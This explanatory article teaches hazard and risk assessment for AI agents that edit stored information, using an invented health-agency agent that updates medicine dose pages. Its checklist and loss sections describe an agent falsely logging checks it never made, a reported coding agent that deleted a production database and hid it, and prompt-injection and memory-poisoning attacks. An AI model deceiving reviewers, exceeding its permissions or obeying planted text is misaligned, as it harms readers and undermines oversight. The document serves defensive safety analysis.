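# Hazard identification and risk assessment for AI agents that can damage information

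## What a hazard assessment is and what counts as damage to information

A hazard assessment is a structured study of how a system could cause harm. Engineers make one before the system goes into use and redo it as the system changes. They list the dangerous states the system can get into, estimate how often each will arise and how bad its effects would be, and choose measures against them. The practice developed for machines that can kill people. In 1949 the US military issued a procedure for examining how each part of a piece of equipment could fail. While studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories drew the first fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The British company ICI worked out a method for chemical plants in the same decade. Aircraft makers now have to show regulators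 a hazard assessment before a new airliner may carry passengers.

AI agents are a newer subject for hazard assessment. An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions with limited human direction. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a database or a publishing system. Many agents have no contact with anything that could physically injure a person, but they can damage information, such as the dose on a web page, the balance in a ledger or the note in a patient's file. The method needs some adaptation for this kind of damage, mostly because people can't tell that a number is wrong just by looking at it.

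### The basic terms

In an invented example, a public health agency uses a "guidance agent" that reads new medical notices and edits the agency's public pages to match. One page gives the dose of a fever medicine for small children.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system want to avoid, such as a parent giving a child too much medicine because of the page. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, in this case a published dose that the source notice does not support. The page could be wrong for an hour at night without misleading anyone, so the hazard can occur without the loss. *Likelihood* is how often the assessors expect the hazard to occur, per edit or per year. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if the hazard led to a loss. For this medicine, it might range from an upset stomach to liver failure. *Risk* combines likelihood and severity.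 A *safeguard*, which many standards call a risk control, lowers likelihood or severity. For example, the agency could set its publishing system to hold every changed dose until a pharmacist approves it. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place, for example because a tired pharmacist might approve a wrong dose.

The standard definition of risk comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the two main international standards bodies wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Under this definition, risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. An assessor with good data can multiply them, but most assessors lack such data, so they assign each a category and look up the pair in a table called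 a risk matrix.

The Generative AI Profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk a little differently, combining the size of the consequences with the probability of an *event* rather than the probability of harm. For the dose page, these two probabilities could be very different. If the agent often publishes wrong doses and a pharmacist corrects nearly all of them within minutes, the event is frequent and the harm is rare. Guide 51 includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm in its single probability, so a low value could depend entirely on one attentive pharmacist. For an agent, it is safer to record separately how often the hazard occurs and the chance that someone notices and undoes it in time, a chance that safety engineers call *controllability*.

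Guide 51's definition of harm also fits information badly, because it covers only injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. On a strict reading, a corrupted page causes no harm until somebody acts on it. Assessors can keep this definition and trace every false page to a possible injury. They can also widen the list of losses to include damage to the public's trust in the agency.

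### The procedure in five steps

The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), a manual for soldiers of every rank, contains about the plainest version of the procedure. It has five steps:

1. Identify the hazards.
2. Assess the hazards.
3. Develop controls and make risk decisions.
4. Implement the controls.
5. Supervise and evaluate.

The Army calls the first two steps risk assessment and the other three management, and it expects units to repeat the whole cycle whenever conditions change.

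To identify a hazard, soldiers describe a source, a mechanism and an outcome. For example, the road is wet, the vehicle hydroplanes, and it leaves the road and hits a tree. They keep asking why until no answer is left. Tripping is not a hazard, because something made the person trip. On the dose page, the source might be a notice that prints the single dose and the daily total in neighbouring columns. The mechanism would be the model copying from the wrong column, and the outcome would be a parent giving a whole day's medicine at once. Soldiers would call the confusing notice the hazard. Software assessors more often use the word only for the state of the system, in this case the wrong page being live, and treat the notice as a cause. Either usage works if everyone on a team follows the same one. For this purpose, the Army's definition has one advantage over Guide 51's, because it includes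 "mission degradation" alongside injury and damaged equipment, and an agency that publishes false guidance is failing at its mission even if no child falls ill.

In the second step, soldiers rate probability in five grades, from frequent to unlikely, and severity in four, from catastrophic to negligible. They rate severity as though the event had already happened, so a death is rated just as severe when it is unlikely. Some probability grades are defined by a rough number of exposures to the hazard. "Frequent" means that the harmful event will occur given about 500 exposures, and "likely" means about 1,000. For an agent, each edit is an exposure, and software can make 500 edits in the time a person makes a handful. A rating like "seldom" can therefore be badly wrong if it is carried over from human work without counting exposures.

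In step three, the planners propose controls, rate the hazard again assuming the controls work, and take the residual risk to a commander who has the authority to accept it. If the available controls cannot bring the risk within what that commander may tolerate, the decision goes up a level. At the health agency, a web editor might accept the risk of clumsy phrasing, while the risk of a wrong dose would go to the medical director. The overall rating can never be lower than that of the worst single hazard, and a commander may set it higher, since several low risks together can amount to a medium one.

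In step three, the planners must also specify who does what, where, when and how for each control. "A pharmacist reviews dose changes" would not pass, because it leaves out which pharmacist does the review, whether it happens before or after publication, and who covers the holidays.

The residual rating holds only if people put the controls in place, which is the fourth step. Leaders decide who will manage the controls, and they brief and train the people who have to carry them out. At the health agency, someone would turn on the hold in the publishing system and teach the pharmacists to use it.

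In the fifth step, leaders check that the controls still work. The U.S. Army warns that people become complacent and neglect a control after using it for a long time without an accident. Approving an agent's edits seems especially likely to cause this complacency, because nearly all of the edits are fine. NIST lists the same weakness among the risks of generative AI, calling it automation bias and over-reliance.

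The Army acknowledges the limits of the ratings, telling soldiers that competence, experience and lessons learned weigh more than "any set of alphanumeric codes". That advice is harder to follow with AI agents, because few organisations have run one long enough to gain much experience.

### Two senses of information integrity

Integrity is one of the three properties that computer security protects, along with confidentiality and availability. Data have integrity when nobody has altered them without authorization. NIST uses the word this way when it lists attacks that could compromise the integrity of training data, code or model weights.

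The same Profile has a separate entry called "information integrity", where the phrase refers to the public's information as a whole. NIST describes the risk that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction or acknowledge uncertainties", or that someone could use for large-scale disinformation.

Integrity in the security sense depends on whether a change was authorised, not on whether it was accurate. An employee who logs in with the right password and types a false dose has not violated it. Breaking in to correct a misprint would violate it, even though the page becomes more accurate. An agent is like the employee. The agency gave its account permission to write, so when the agent publishes a wrong dose, the access log records an authorised change, and the usual security monitoring would have nothing to flag. The public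 sense of integrity would cover the false dose, but only loosely, because it mainly addresses the flood of unreliable content rather than one wrong digit in an official table.

A usable definition for agents must draw on both. Information has integrity when it is accurate, only those authorized to change it have done so, and a reader can trace it to its source.

### Four kinds of damage

NIST's Profile lists twelve risks, and one bad edit by an agent could fall under several of them: confabulation, information integrity, information security, and excessive trust in AI systems. So it helps to sort the damage by what happened to the information instead.

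*False content* is the most obvious kind of damage, as when the notice gives 5 millilitres and the page gives 7.5. NIST uses the term confabulation for when a model confidently produces falsehoods. It treats this as a natural result of how language models work, because they predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, and likely text is not always true. An agent can also publish false content without confabulating, by accurately copying a notice that was already wrong.

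*Silent alteration* can leave every sentence on a page true. For example, staff ask the agent to update a telephone number. It does so, but it also tidies the paragraph below and drops the line telling parents of very young babies to see a doctor first. A fact-checker would find no error in the new page and could detect the omission only by comparing it with the old version.

*Lost provenance* means that nobody can trace the information to its source. For example, the agent may have removed the link to the notice, or merged three notices into one paragraph. The dose is correct and no reader is harmed that day, but when the manufacturer later withdraws one of the notices, the agency cannot tell which of its pages depend on it.

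The last kind of damage is *deception of a person*, in which somebody comes to believe something false about the information's standing or the agent's work. The agent might log that it checked the dose against the notice when it hadn't, or leave a pharmacist's name on a version the pharmacist never saw. An assessor can record this without settling whether a language model intends anything. Deception deserves its own heading because a false record of checking takes away a reviewer's reason to look for errors they could otherwise find, such as a false dose, a missing warning or a missing link.

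### Why an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot can produce all of this too. But when it tells a parent the wrong dose, the error reaches one person, who knows that a chatbot wrote it and can choose to doubt it. NIST's account of confabulation mostly concerns situations like this, where harm occurs when users believe the false content and then act on it or pass it on.

An agent with write access changes the record that people use to check what a chatbot told them. Parents who open the dose page see the agency's name at the top. A pharmacy's software may copy the table overnight, and any error stays in the copy after the agency corrects the page. Search engines and chatbots may treat the page as an authority, and the agent may later use it as a source for another edit. A chatbot's answer also has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's command to publish may take effect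 without anyone else's involvement.

Legal definitions do not distinguish chatbots from agents that can write to stored data. The AI Act's definition of "AI system" covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Chatbots and agents both fit, so the assessor has to make the distinction.

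### Who requires such assessments

In the European Union the assessment is a legal duty, although it does not bind anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must maintain a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate those risks under intended use and foreseeable misuse, consider what monitoring finds after release, and adopt measures in response. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, must be acceptable, but the article gives no figure for acceptable risk.

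This is recognisably the Army's cycle, but it applies to a narrow range of AI systems. Apart from AI in regulated products, the high-risk category covers certain uses in eight areas. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that edits health advice would probably fall outside all of them. Even within these areas, damage to information counts only so far as it threatens somebody's health, safety or rights.

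The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postpones Article 9, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Providers preparing for Article 9 therefore have no harmonised standard on risk management to follow.

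The United States has guidance rather than a duty. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use in any sector, and organised it around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Generative AI Profile followed in July 2024. A year later, the White House told NIST in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised in *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) that organisations relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against the risks it would no longer mention.

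The practical loss may be modest for assessments of agents that edit records. The instruction mentions the framework but not the Profile, where NIST describes information integrity as a risk. Confabulation and unauthorised alteration would also remain risks whatever they were called. An assessor would mainly lose an official source to cite for harm to the public's information as a whole.

NIST has not finished the revision. According to a notice in its online resource centre, which cites the Action Plan, a revised version is in progress, and the page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still offers version 1.0 for download. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, as updated on 30 September 2026, had no announcement of a new version. According to that page, NIST is incorporating the term "super intelligence" into its communications under an executive order dated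 29 September, so the revised framework may appear under a different name.

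## Setting the limits of the system and naming the losses

Before listing hazards, assessors have to decide what system they are assessing and which outcomes they want to avoid. An agent's risks depend heavily on its settings, so two teams that define "the agent" differently can reach opposite conclusions that are both correct.

### Describing the system

Assessors need more than a product's name to define the system they are assessing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each deployment of an agent at a bank, because a product with read-only access to a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. The record covers the model and its version, the software around the model, the tools, the credentials, where the agent runs, who is responsible for it, and the date. IMDA's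 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, also counts instructions and memory among an agent's parts. When the main harm is to information, the record should include the people who review the agent's work and the people who read it.

The guidance agent and its figures are invented, but its record might read as follows. The health agency rents a language model from a vendor and runs it inside a program of its own, which gives the model four tools. One fetches new notices from the medicines regulator, drug manufacturers and the agency's own doctors. Another searches the agency's 2,000 public guidance pages. A third rewrites a page, and the last publishes it. The model has written instructions to keep the pages in line with the notices, and a file of notes that keeps reminders between runs, such as to give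 children's doses in millilitres.

The agent's account can change and publish any of the 2,000 pages, but it cannot delete pages or create other accounts. It makes 200 edits a week, or 10,400 a year, so the average page changes about five times a year. Two web editors and a pharmacist can correct any page or restore an older version, but nobody has to approve an edit before it goes live. Parents, patients and nurses read the pages. Pharmacy software copies the dose tables overnight, and a charity translates some of the pages for recent immigrants. The agency uses the agent only to update existing pages from notices. It does not let the agent write new pages or answer questions from the public.

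### Khlaaf's case for an operating envelope

An assessment's *operating envelope* is the stated set of uses, users, data, tools and permissions for which it holds. In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without one.

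Khlaaf observes that most audits of algorithms test a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. But the harm an error does depends on the use, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that assessing its risk becomes "intractable". Khlaaf proposes specifying the conditions in which a model is designed to work, as engineers do for self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf concludes that insisting on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task would be unproductive.

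The comparison with cars is imperfect because rain is fairly easy to detect, while a notice outside the guidance agent's job looks much like any other notice. Hsu and colleagues want an agent to recognise when a request falls outside its assessed domain and then stop or ask for help, but a model can get this wrong. The permissions in an envelope limit an agent more reliably than the description of its use does. An account without the right to delete pages cannot delete them, whereas an agent told to handle only medicines might still edit a page about vaccines.

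Khlaaf divides the envelope into five categories and asks assessors to consider every one, even those that don't look like sources of risk:

- *Application* is the field of use. The guidance agent's field is human health, with some overlap into government.
- *Users* covers far more than the person at the keyboard. It includes the people whom the data describe and those who label training data. It also lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because a person who is there to correct errors does a different job from one who is there to be accountable.
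- *Vector* is the route by which harm gets in or spreads, such as training data, input data, the model or an interface. For the guidance agent, the incoming notices and the publishing tool matter most.
- *Protected characteristics* are those familiar from discrimination law, such as age, disability, language and race. They might seem to have little to do with a dose page, but a wrong dose endangers a small child more than an adult, and immigrants who rely on the charity's translations may get corrections late.
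- *Assets* are what the organisation itself could lose, such as data, computing power, money and staff. The agency's main asset here is the pages and their version history.

Each category becomes a column in a worksheet, and each hazard becomes a row. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a program that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is training data that do not properly represent some groups of people, and the trigger is use on non-white skin. The category entries are human health, end user, training data, race and data, and the effect is a greater risk of missing a cancer. In a row for the guidance agent, the hazard could be a published dose that the notice does not support. The trigger would be a notice that prints the single dose next to the daily total, and the category entries would be human health, end user, input data, age and data.

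None of these categories records what an agent is allowed to do, so the row for an agent that publishes pages could look the same as the row for one that only suggests wording. Later work includes this information. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) starts its formal definition of an envelope with the set of actions the agent has authority to perform, and Hsu and colleagues require separate lists of permitted and prohibited actions.

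### Agents without a fixed job

Vendors sell many agents as assistants for almost any office task, and customers often want that. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that an ordinary risk process requires a full list of activities before deployment, and that no such list can exist for these agents. Assessors will not sign off on behaviour they cannot characterise, so many agents never get beyond the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until a traditional assessment fits. This works, but it leaves mostly narrow, procedural tasks and gives up much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

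Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, consider only agents with a specific task because they find it difficult to write precise safety requirements for anything broader. Khlaaf would allow a general model but require a separate assessment for each intended use. A risk that appears in several uses can have a different source and different consequences in each.

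This reply works better for the buyer than for the vendor. The health agency may have rented a model that can also write poems and book flights, but the agency has one job for the model and can assess that job. The vendor doesn't know what most customers will do with the model. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a shared catalogue of capabilities could supply evidence to many assessments and reduce the work each one takes, though every deployed combination would still need its own assessment.

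A vendor might also be tempted to advertise an agent for every use but assess its risks for only a few. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would partly prevent this under the AI Act. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the marketing promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers mention recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions in their marketing.

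For agents that have no fixed job, Reid and colleagues suggest approving each of an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or treating the agent as an apprentice that builds up a record over time, though they point out that nobody can hold an AI answerable as they would an employee. Some banks run platforms on which staff continually build new agents, and Hsu and colleagues would assess the limits that the software imposes on every agent built there. They acknowledge that these limits are no evidence that any agent's work is good. This is a serious weakness when the concern is damage to information, since the guidance agent would do most of its damage through edits that its account is permitted to make.

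### Turning values into losses

Once the assessors have described the system, they can ask what they want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of looking for hazards in commands and feedback, suggests listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss.

Doshi and colleagues identify losses for a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. The user is a direct stakeholder who values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting are indirect stakeholders who value timely notice, so another loss is hearing about a change too late. In one example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for the user's appointment at a sexual health clinic and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues.

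Many of the people whom the guidance agent could harm will never use it, and some will never visit the agency's website. A page might wrongly report that a manufacturer has recalled a medicine, or that a clinic has stopped giving vaccinations. A parent might read the charity's translation months after the agency corrected the original. The invented agency might end up with these five losses:

| Stakeholder | What they value | Loss |
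|---|---|---|
| Parents and patients | Safe treatment | Someone comes to harm by following the agency's guidance |
| Manufacturers and clinics that the pages mention | A fair account of what they do | A business loses customers over something untrue |
| Readers of copies and translations | Current advice | Someone follows advice that the agency has withdrawn |
| The agency's pharmacist | Professional standing | The pharmacist takes the blame for text that they never saw |
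| The agency | The public's trust | People ignore the agency's guidance, including the parts that are right |

Listing the loss to readers of copies separately from the harm to parents and patients is useful because the agency cannot correct other people's copies. A strict assessor might merge the two, since the injury could be the same.

"The model hallucinates" does not belong in the table. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components or causes in a loss, because assessors who start from one cause tend to overlook the others. A person could also type the wrong dose, and the harm to the child would be the same. The losses also should not simply be the agent's instructions in the negative, because, as Khlaaf stresses, a system can do harm while meeting its specification. The guidance agent would do this whenever it accurately copied an incorrect notice.

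Losses can involve things the designers don't control, but Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the parts the designers can influence at least somewhat. In their example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or perhaps the location of the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material. Similarly, the health agency cannot control when a pharmacy's software copies the dose table, but it can influence what the table contains at that moment.

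In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that a fixed system boundary makes assessors miss hazards. They looked beyond the boundary when they analysed a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to suggest entries. They found 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Some were worth identifying, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Others were minor, and they admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. A sensible compromise is to list stakeholders generously and then choose a handful of losses.

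Leveson and Thomas also tell assessors to write down any loss they exclude. The health agency might exclude leaks of confidential information because the agent reads only public notices. The exclusion would be reasonable until somebody gave the agent access to unpublished notices.

### If the agent may only draft

If the agency takes away the publishing tool and has a person publish the agent's drafts, the five losses stay the same, but the agent can no longer cause most of them alone. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes and grade them by reversibility. They call drafting for a person "fully reversible" and publishing "hard to reverse".

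The assessment now depends on whoever publishes the drafts. If each draft takes ten minutes to check (another invented figure), 200 drafts a week take about 33 hours. A pharmacist who already has a full-time job will probably start approving drafts without checking them. Where the logs show reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent by how it operates in practice, regardless of its settings. Drafting also creates a hazard, because an urgent notice that lowers a dose could sit in the queue over a weekend while the old dose stays online.

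The assessors should also check that the agent can't publish. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows only read access while the agent's credential still permits writing. An instruction in the prompt not to publish would be a weaker safeguard than an account without permission to publish.

The agency can set different rules for different tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security. The health agency could let its agent publish new telephone numbers but only draft doses. It would then have two envelopes and should assess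 each.

### Signs of a badly set boundary

An assessment that mentions human review but leaves the reviewer out of the system is probably too narrow. It should specify how many edits the reviewer sees, how long they have for each, and whether the screen shows the old text and the source notice next to the new text. Without these details, the assessors are counting on a safeguard they have not examined.

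Another sign is that the assessment treats an error as fixed once the agency corrects its own page. The record should list who copies the pages, how often, and whether corrections reach them. If nobody at the agency knows, the assessors should assume that errors survive in the copies.

A boundary that was once right may also move. Suppose the web editors connect the guidance agent to an email inbox so that manufacturers can send notices directly. The publishing tool hasn't changed, but anyone who knows the address can now put text in front of the agent, including text disguised as an instruction, an attack called *prompt injection*. According to Hsu and colleagues, a new use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, or a change of model that could alter behaviour would ordinarily void the old assessment. Reid and colleagues add that some agents can find new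 tools and channels while they run, so the boundary can move without any staff deciding to move it.

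## Finding hazards with checklists, component failures and guide words

After describing the system and naming the losses, assessors work out which states of the system could lead to those losses. Few people do this well without prompts, so engineers have developed methods that supply questions. With a checklist, a team reviews problems that others have already encountered. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each component could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), it goes through the work step by step and asks how each step could depart from its purpose.

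### Checklists

To use a checklist, a team needs only a published list and the description of its own system. For each entry, the team should write down how the problem could arise in its system or why it could not, just as it records its reasons for excluding a loss.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a list of ten risks for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, match six of the ten to named incidents. Applied to the invented guidance agent, the list might give this:

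| OWASP's entry | What happens | In the guidance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Text that the agent reads changes its goal | Hidden text in a notice tells it to delete a warning |
| Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a tool it may use | A badly worded notice leads it to rewrite pages about other medicines |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acquires authority it should not have | Someone lends it an editor's login, so it can delete pages |
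| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A component from outside carries malicious content | An update to the search tool slips instructions into its results |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code | Excluded, because none of its tools runs code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory steers later work | A planted note tells it to trust one manufacturer over the regulator |
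| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges or alters agents' messages | Excluded, because it works alone |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | The nearest match is pharmacy software copying a wrong dose |
| Exploitation of human trust | People approve something harmful because the agent sounds sure | It logs a check it never made, and an editor doesn't look |
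| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | It rewrites pages that no notice mentions |

That is a reasonable number of hazards to find in an hour, but OWASP is mainly concerned with security. In most of the short definitions of the ten entries in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the harm starts with an attacker. One exception is the example for rogue agents, a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. According to the company's chief executive, it then "hid it and lied about it". The guidance agent's most obvious hazard, copying the daily total from the column next to the single dose, also needs no attacker, but it has no entry of its own. OWASP put misinformation on a separate list for language models in 2025, so a team that used only the agent list could easily miss this hazard.

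The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, comes closer to honest error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways in which a group of agents under one organisation's control can fail, and concentrate on unreliability rather than attack or deception. The guidance agent works alone, but suppose the health agency adds a second agent, built on the same model, to check each edit before publication. The six could then look like this:

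- *Cascading reliability failures:* the editing agent misreads a dose, and the checking agent uses that dose to "correct" a related page.
- *Communication failures:* the editing agent's message leaves out that the dose is for children under two.
- *Monoculture collapse:* both agents misread neighbouring columns, because similar models tend to have the same weaknesses.
- *Conformity bias:* the checking agent notices a discrepancy but drops it when the editing agent repeats its answer.
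- *Deficient theory of mind:* the editing agent proceeds as if the checking agent had the notice, when it has only the new page.
- *Mixed motives:* the agency has told one agent to clear the queue and the other to avoid needless rejections, so neither slows down for a difficult notice.

A second agent looks like a pure gain until someone goes through these.

Still, somebody had to know about the neighbouring columns to get from "monoculture collapse" to a hazard. Khlaaf complains that catalogues of AI harms in general don't show how a harm applies to a particular system, what would follow from it, how probable it is, or how to find it. The order of a list doesn't help much either, because a higher ranking for a risk doesn't make an agent with the same permissions more dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems...* that OWASP moved excessive agency, meaning too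 much freedom to act, from sixth to third in its 2026 list for language models.

### Component failures

FMEA starts from a list of the system's parts and what each part is for. For each part, the team asks how it could fail, what could cause the failure, what would follow, how anyone would notice, and what already guards against it. Each answer goes in its own column of a worksheet. Manufacturers often add ratings and multiply them into a *risk priority number*, but a team can find hazards without one.

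Here are three rows for the guidance agent:

| Component and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Sign of failure | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: fetch the notice now in force | It fetches a superseded notice | The regulator keeps both versions online under one title | The page gives a withdrawn dose | The regulator's index shows a later date | None |
| Memory: keep reminders between runs | A note gives the old strength of a syrup that is now twice as strong | Nobody set an expiry date for notes | The agent converts milligrams wrongly, and the page gives double the dose | The note and the current label disagree | None |
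| Publishing tool: put the whole edit online | It updates the text but not the dose table | The website times out halfway | Pharmacy software copies the old dose | The table differs from the text | Version history, once someone notices |

A reviewer who read only the agent's draft would miss the failure in the last row, because the draft is correct. FMEA is good at finding this kind of fault, which lies in the software around the model.

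The first row depends on how the worksheet words the function of retrieval. If the function were "fetch a notice about the medicine", the tool would not have failed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, so a team that checks the components one at a time can find no fault in any of them and miss how the accident could happen.

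Khlaaf's objection to FMEA goes further. The method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers know roughly how long a component lasts and how long it takes to repair. Software fails systematically, meaning that the fault is in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. In Khlaaf's example, two processes wrongly use the same variable at once, and only a change to the design will remove the fault. Khlaaf thinks that measuring such a system as though its parts failed at random is infeasible and distracts from the design mistake. FMEA's focus on parts also misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Khlaaf thinks both problems are worse for machine learning and would use FMEA only to find defects in components, as part of a broader assessment.

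If a pump has a one in a thousand chance of failing, adding a second pump helps a lot. But if a model misreads a column in notices with a certain layout, a second copy of the model may misread it too. A language model's errors are partly random, since it can give different answers to the same notice on different runs, but the layout still makes errors more likely in both copies.

In effect, Pan and colleagues reply by keeping FMEA's questions and leaving out its scores. Their worksheet summary has columns for failure modes, causes, detectable signs, and controls. They also look beyond components and examine the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, whether the agent stays within its authority, and the network of agents and people around it. One of their failure modes, "zombie memory", covers the outdated syrup note. They warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents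 without evidence that the agents fail independently.

This addresses the complaint about failure rates, since using a worksheet with no rates doesn't require assuming that anything fails at random. It addresses the complaint about parts less well. Once the rows include conduct and governance, the team is no longer working through a list of parts and needs another way to know when to stop. The summary also lacks a column for effects, which an assessor should put back because without it nobody can connect a failure to a loss.

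*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined by hand a sample of 385 from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 open-source agent projects. The two most common root causes were data in a format that the next component did not expect (28.0%) and changes in other software that the project relied on (21.9%). Both are systematic, as Khlaaf would predict. They also arise mostly where components meet, so a team using FMEA should give each connection between components its own row.

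### Guide words

HAZOP grew out of ICI's work on chemical plants. The team starts with a description of the process, divided into steps, and a statement of what each step should achieve. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to each step to find ways the step could deviate from that intent. In a chemical plant, applying "no" to flow suggests a blocked pipe, and applying "more" to pressure suggests a burst pipe. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action it wants taken.

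The guide words apply to information surprisingly well. In one step, for example, the guidance agent rewrites the fever medicine page to match a new notice. The page should give the notice's dose and all its warnings from the day the notice takes effect, and nothing else on the page should change.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The page omits a warning | The agent drops a line while shortening a paragraph | A parent treats a very young baby at home instead of seeing a doctor |
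| More | The dose is too high | It copies the daily total | A child gets a whole day's medicine at once |
| Less | The dose is too low | It copies the row for younger children | The fever persists, and the parent adds a second medicine |
| As well as | Other text changes too | It "improves" the next paragraph | Advice that was right becomes wrong |
| Part of | The page cuts a quotation short | "Every four hours" stays, but "up to four times a day" goes | A parent gives six doses a day instead of four |
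| Reverse | The page gives the opposite advice | It loses a "not" | A parent combines two medicines that the notice says to keep apart |
| Other than | The page follows the wrong source | It opens the notice for adult tablets | A child gets an adult dose |
| Early | The page changes before the notice takes effect | It ignores the start date | A parent measures the dose for a new, weaker syrup from an old, stronger bottle |
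| Late | The page is out of date | The notice waits in a queue | A parent follows a dose that the regulator has lowered |

Some of these hazards would be hard to find any other way. In the "part of" row, every word on the page comes from the notice. In the "early" row, the page matches the notice exactly and is dangerous only because parents still have the old bottles.

The table covers only the page's content and timing. To find lost provenance, the team has to apply the same guide words to the link to the source. "No" then gives a missing link, and "other than" gives a link to the wrong notice. For the agent's log, "other than" gives a record of a check that never took place. Applying nine guide words to three properties of each of five steps makes 135 combinations, and someone has to decide which of them are meaningless.

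HAZOP also depends on the intended process being right, so it does not catch the error when an agent faithfully copies a misprint in the notice. Analysts can fix this by including the writing of the notice as a step, even though it happens outside the agency.

The bigger difficulty is that an agent chooses its own steps. The pipes in a chemical plant stay fixed, but the guidance agent might search before fetching in one run and skip the search in the next. The team should therefore work from logs of actual runs and the written instructions, and treat any step that appears only in the logs as a finding. Even then, a guide-word study considers one deviation at a time. Trouble that comes from several parts exchanging commands and feedback is easier to find with STPA.

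### Can a list of hazards be complete?

Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that no team can verify that its list of hazards is complete before a system goes into use, because some failures come to light only through accidents, often years later. Companies also tend to keep their accident records private, so other teams can't learn from them. Siddique adds that five experienced engineers would analyse the same system in five different ways, and regards this as legitimate disagreement rather than a lack of skill.

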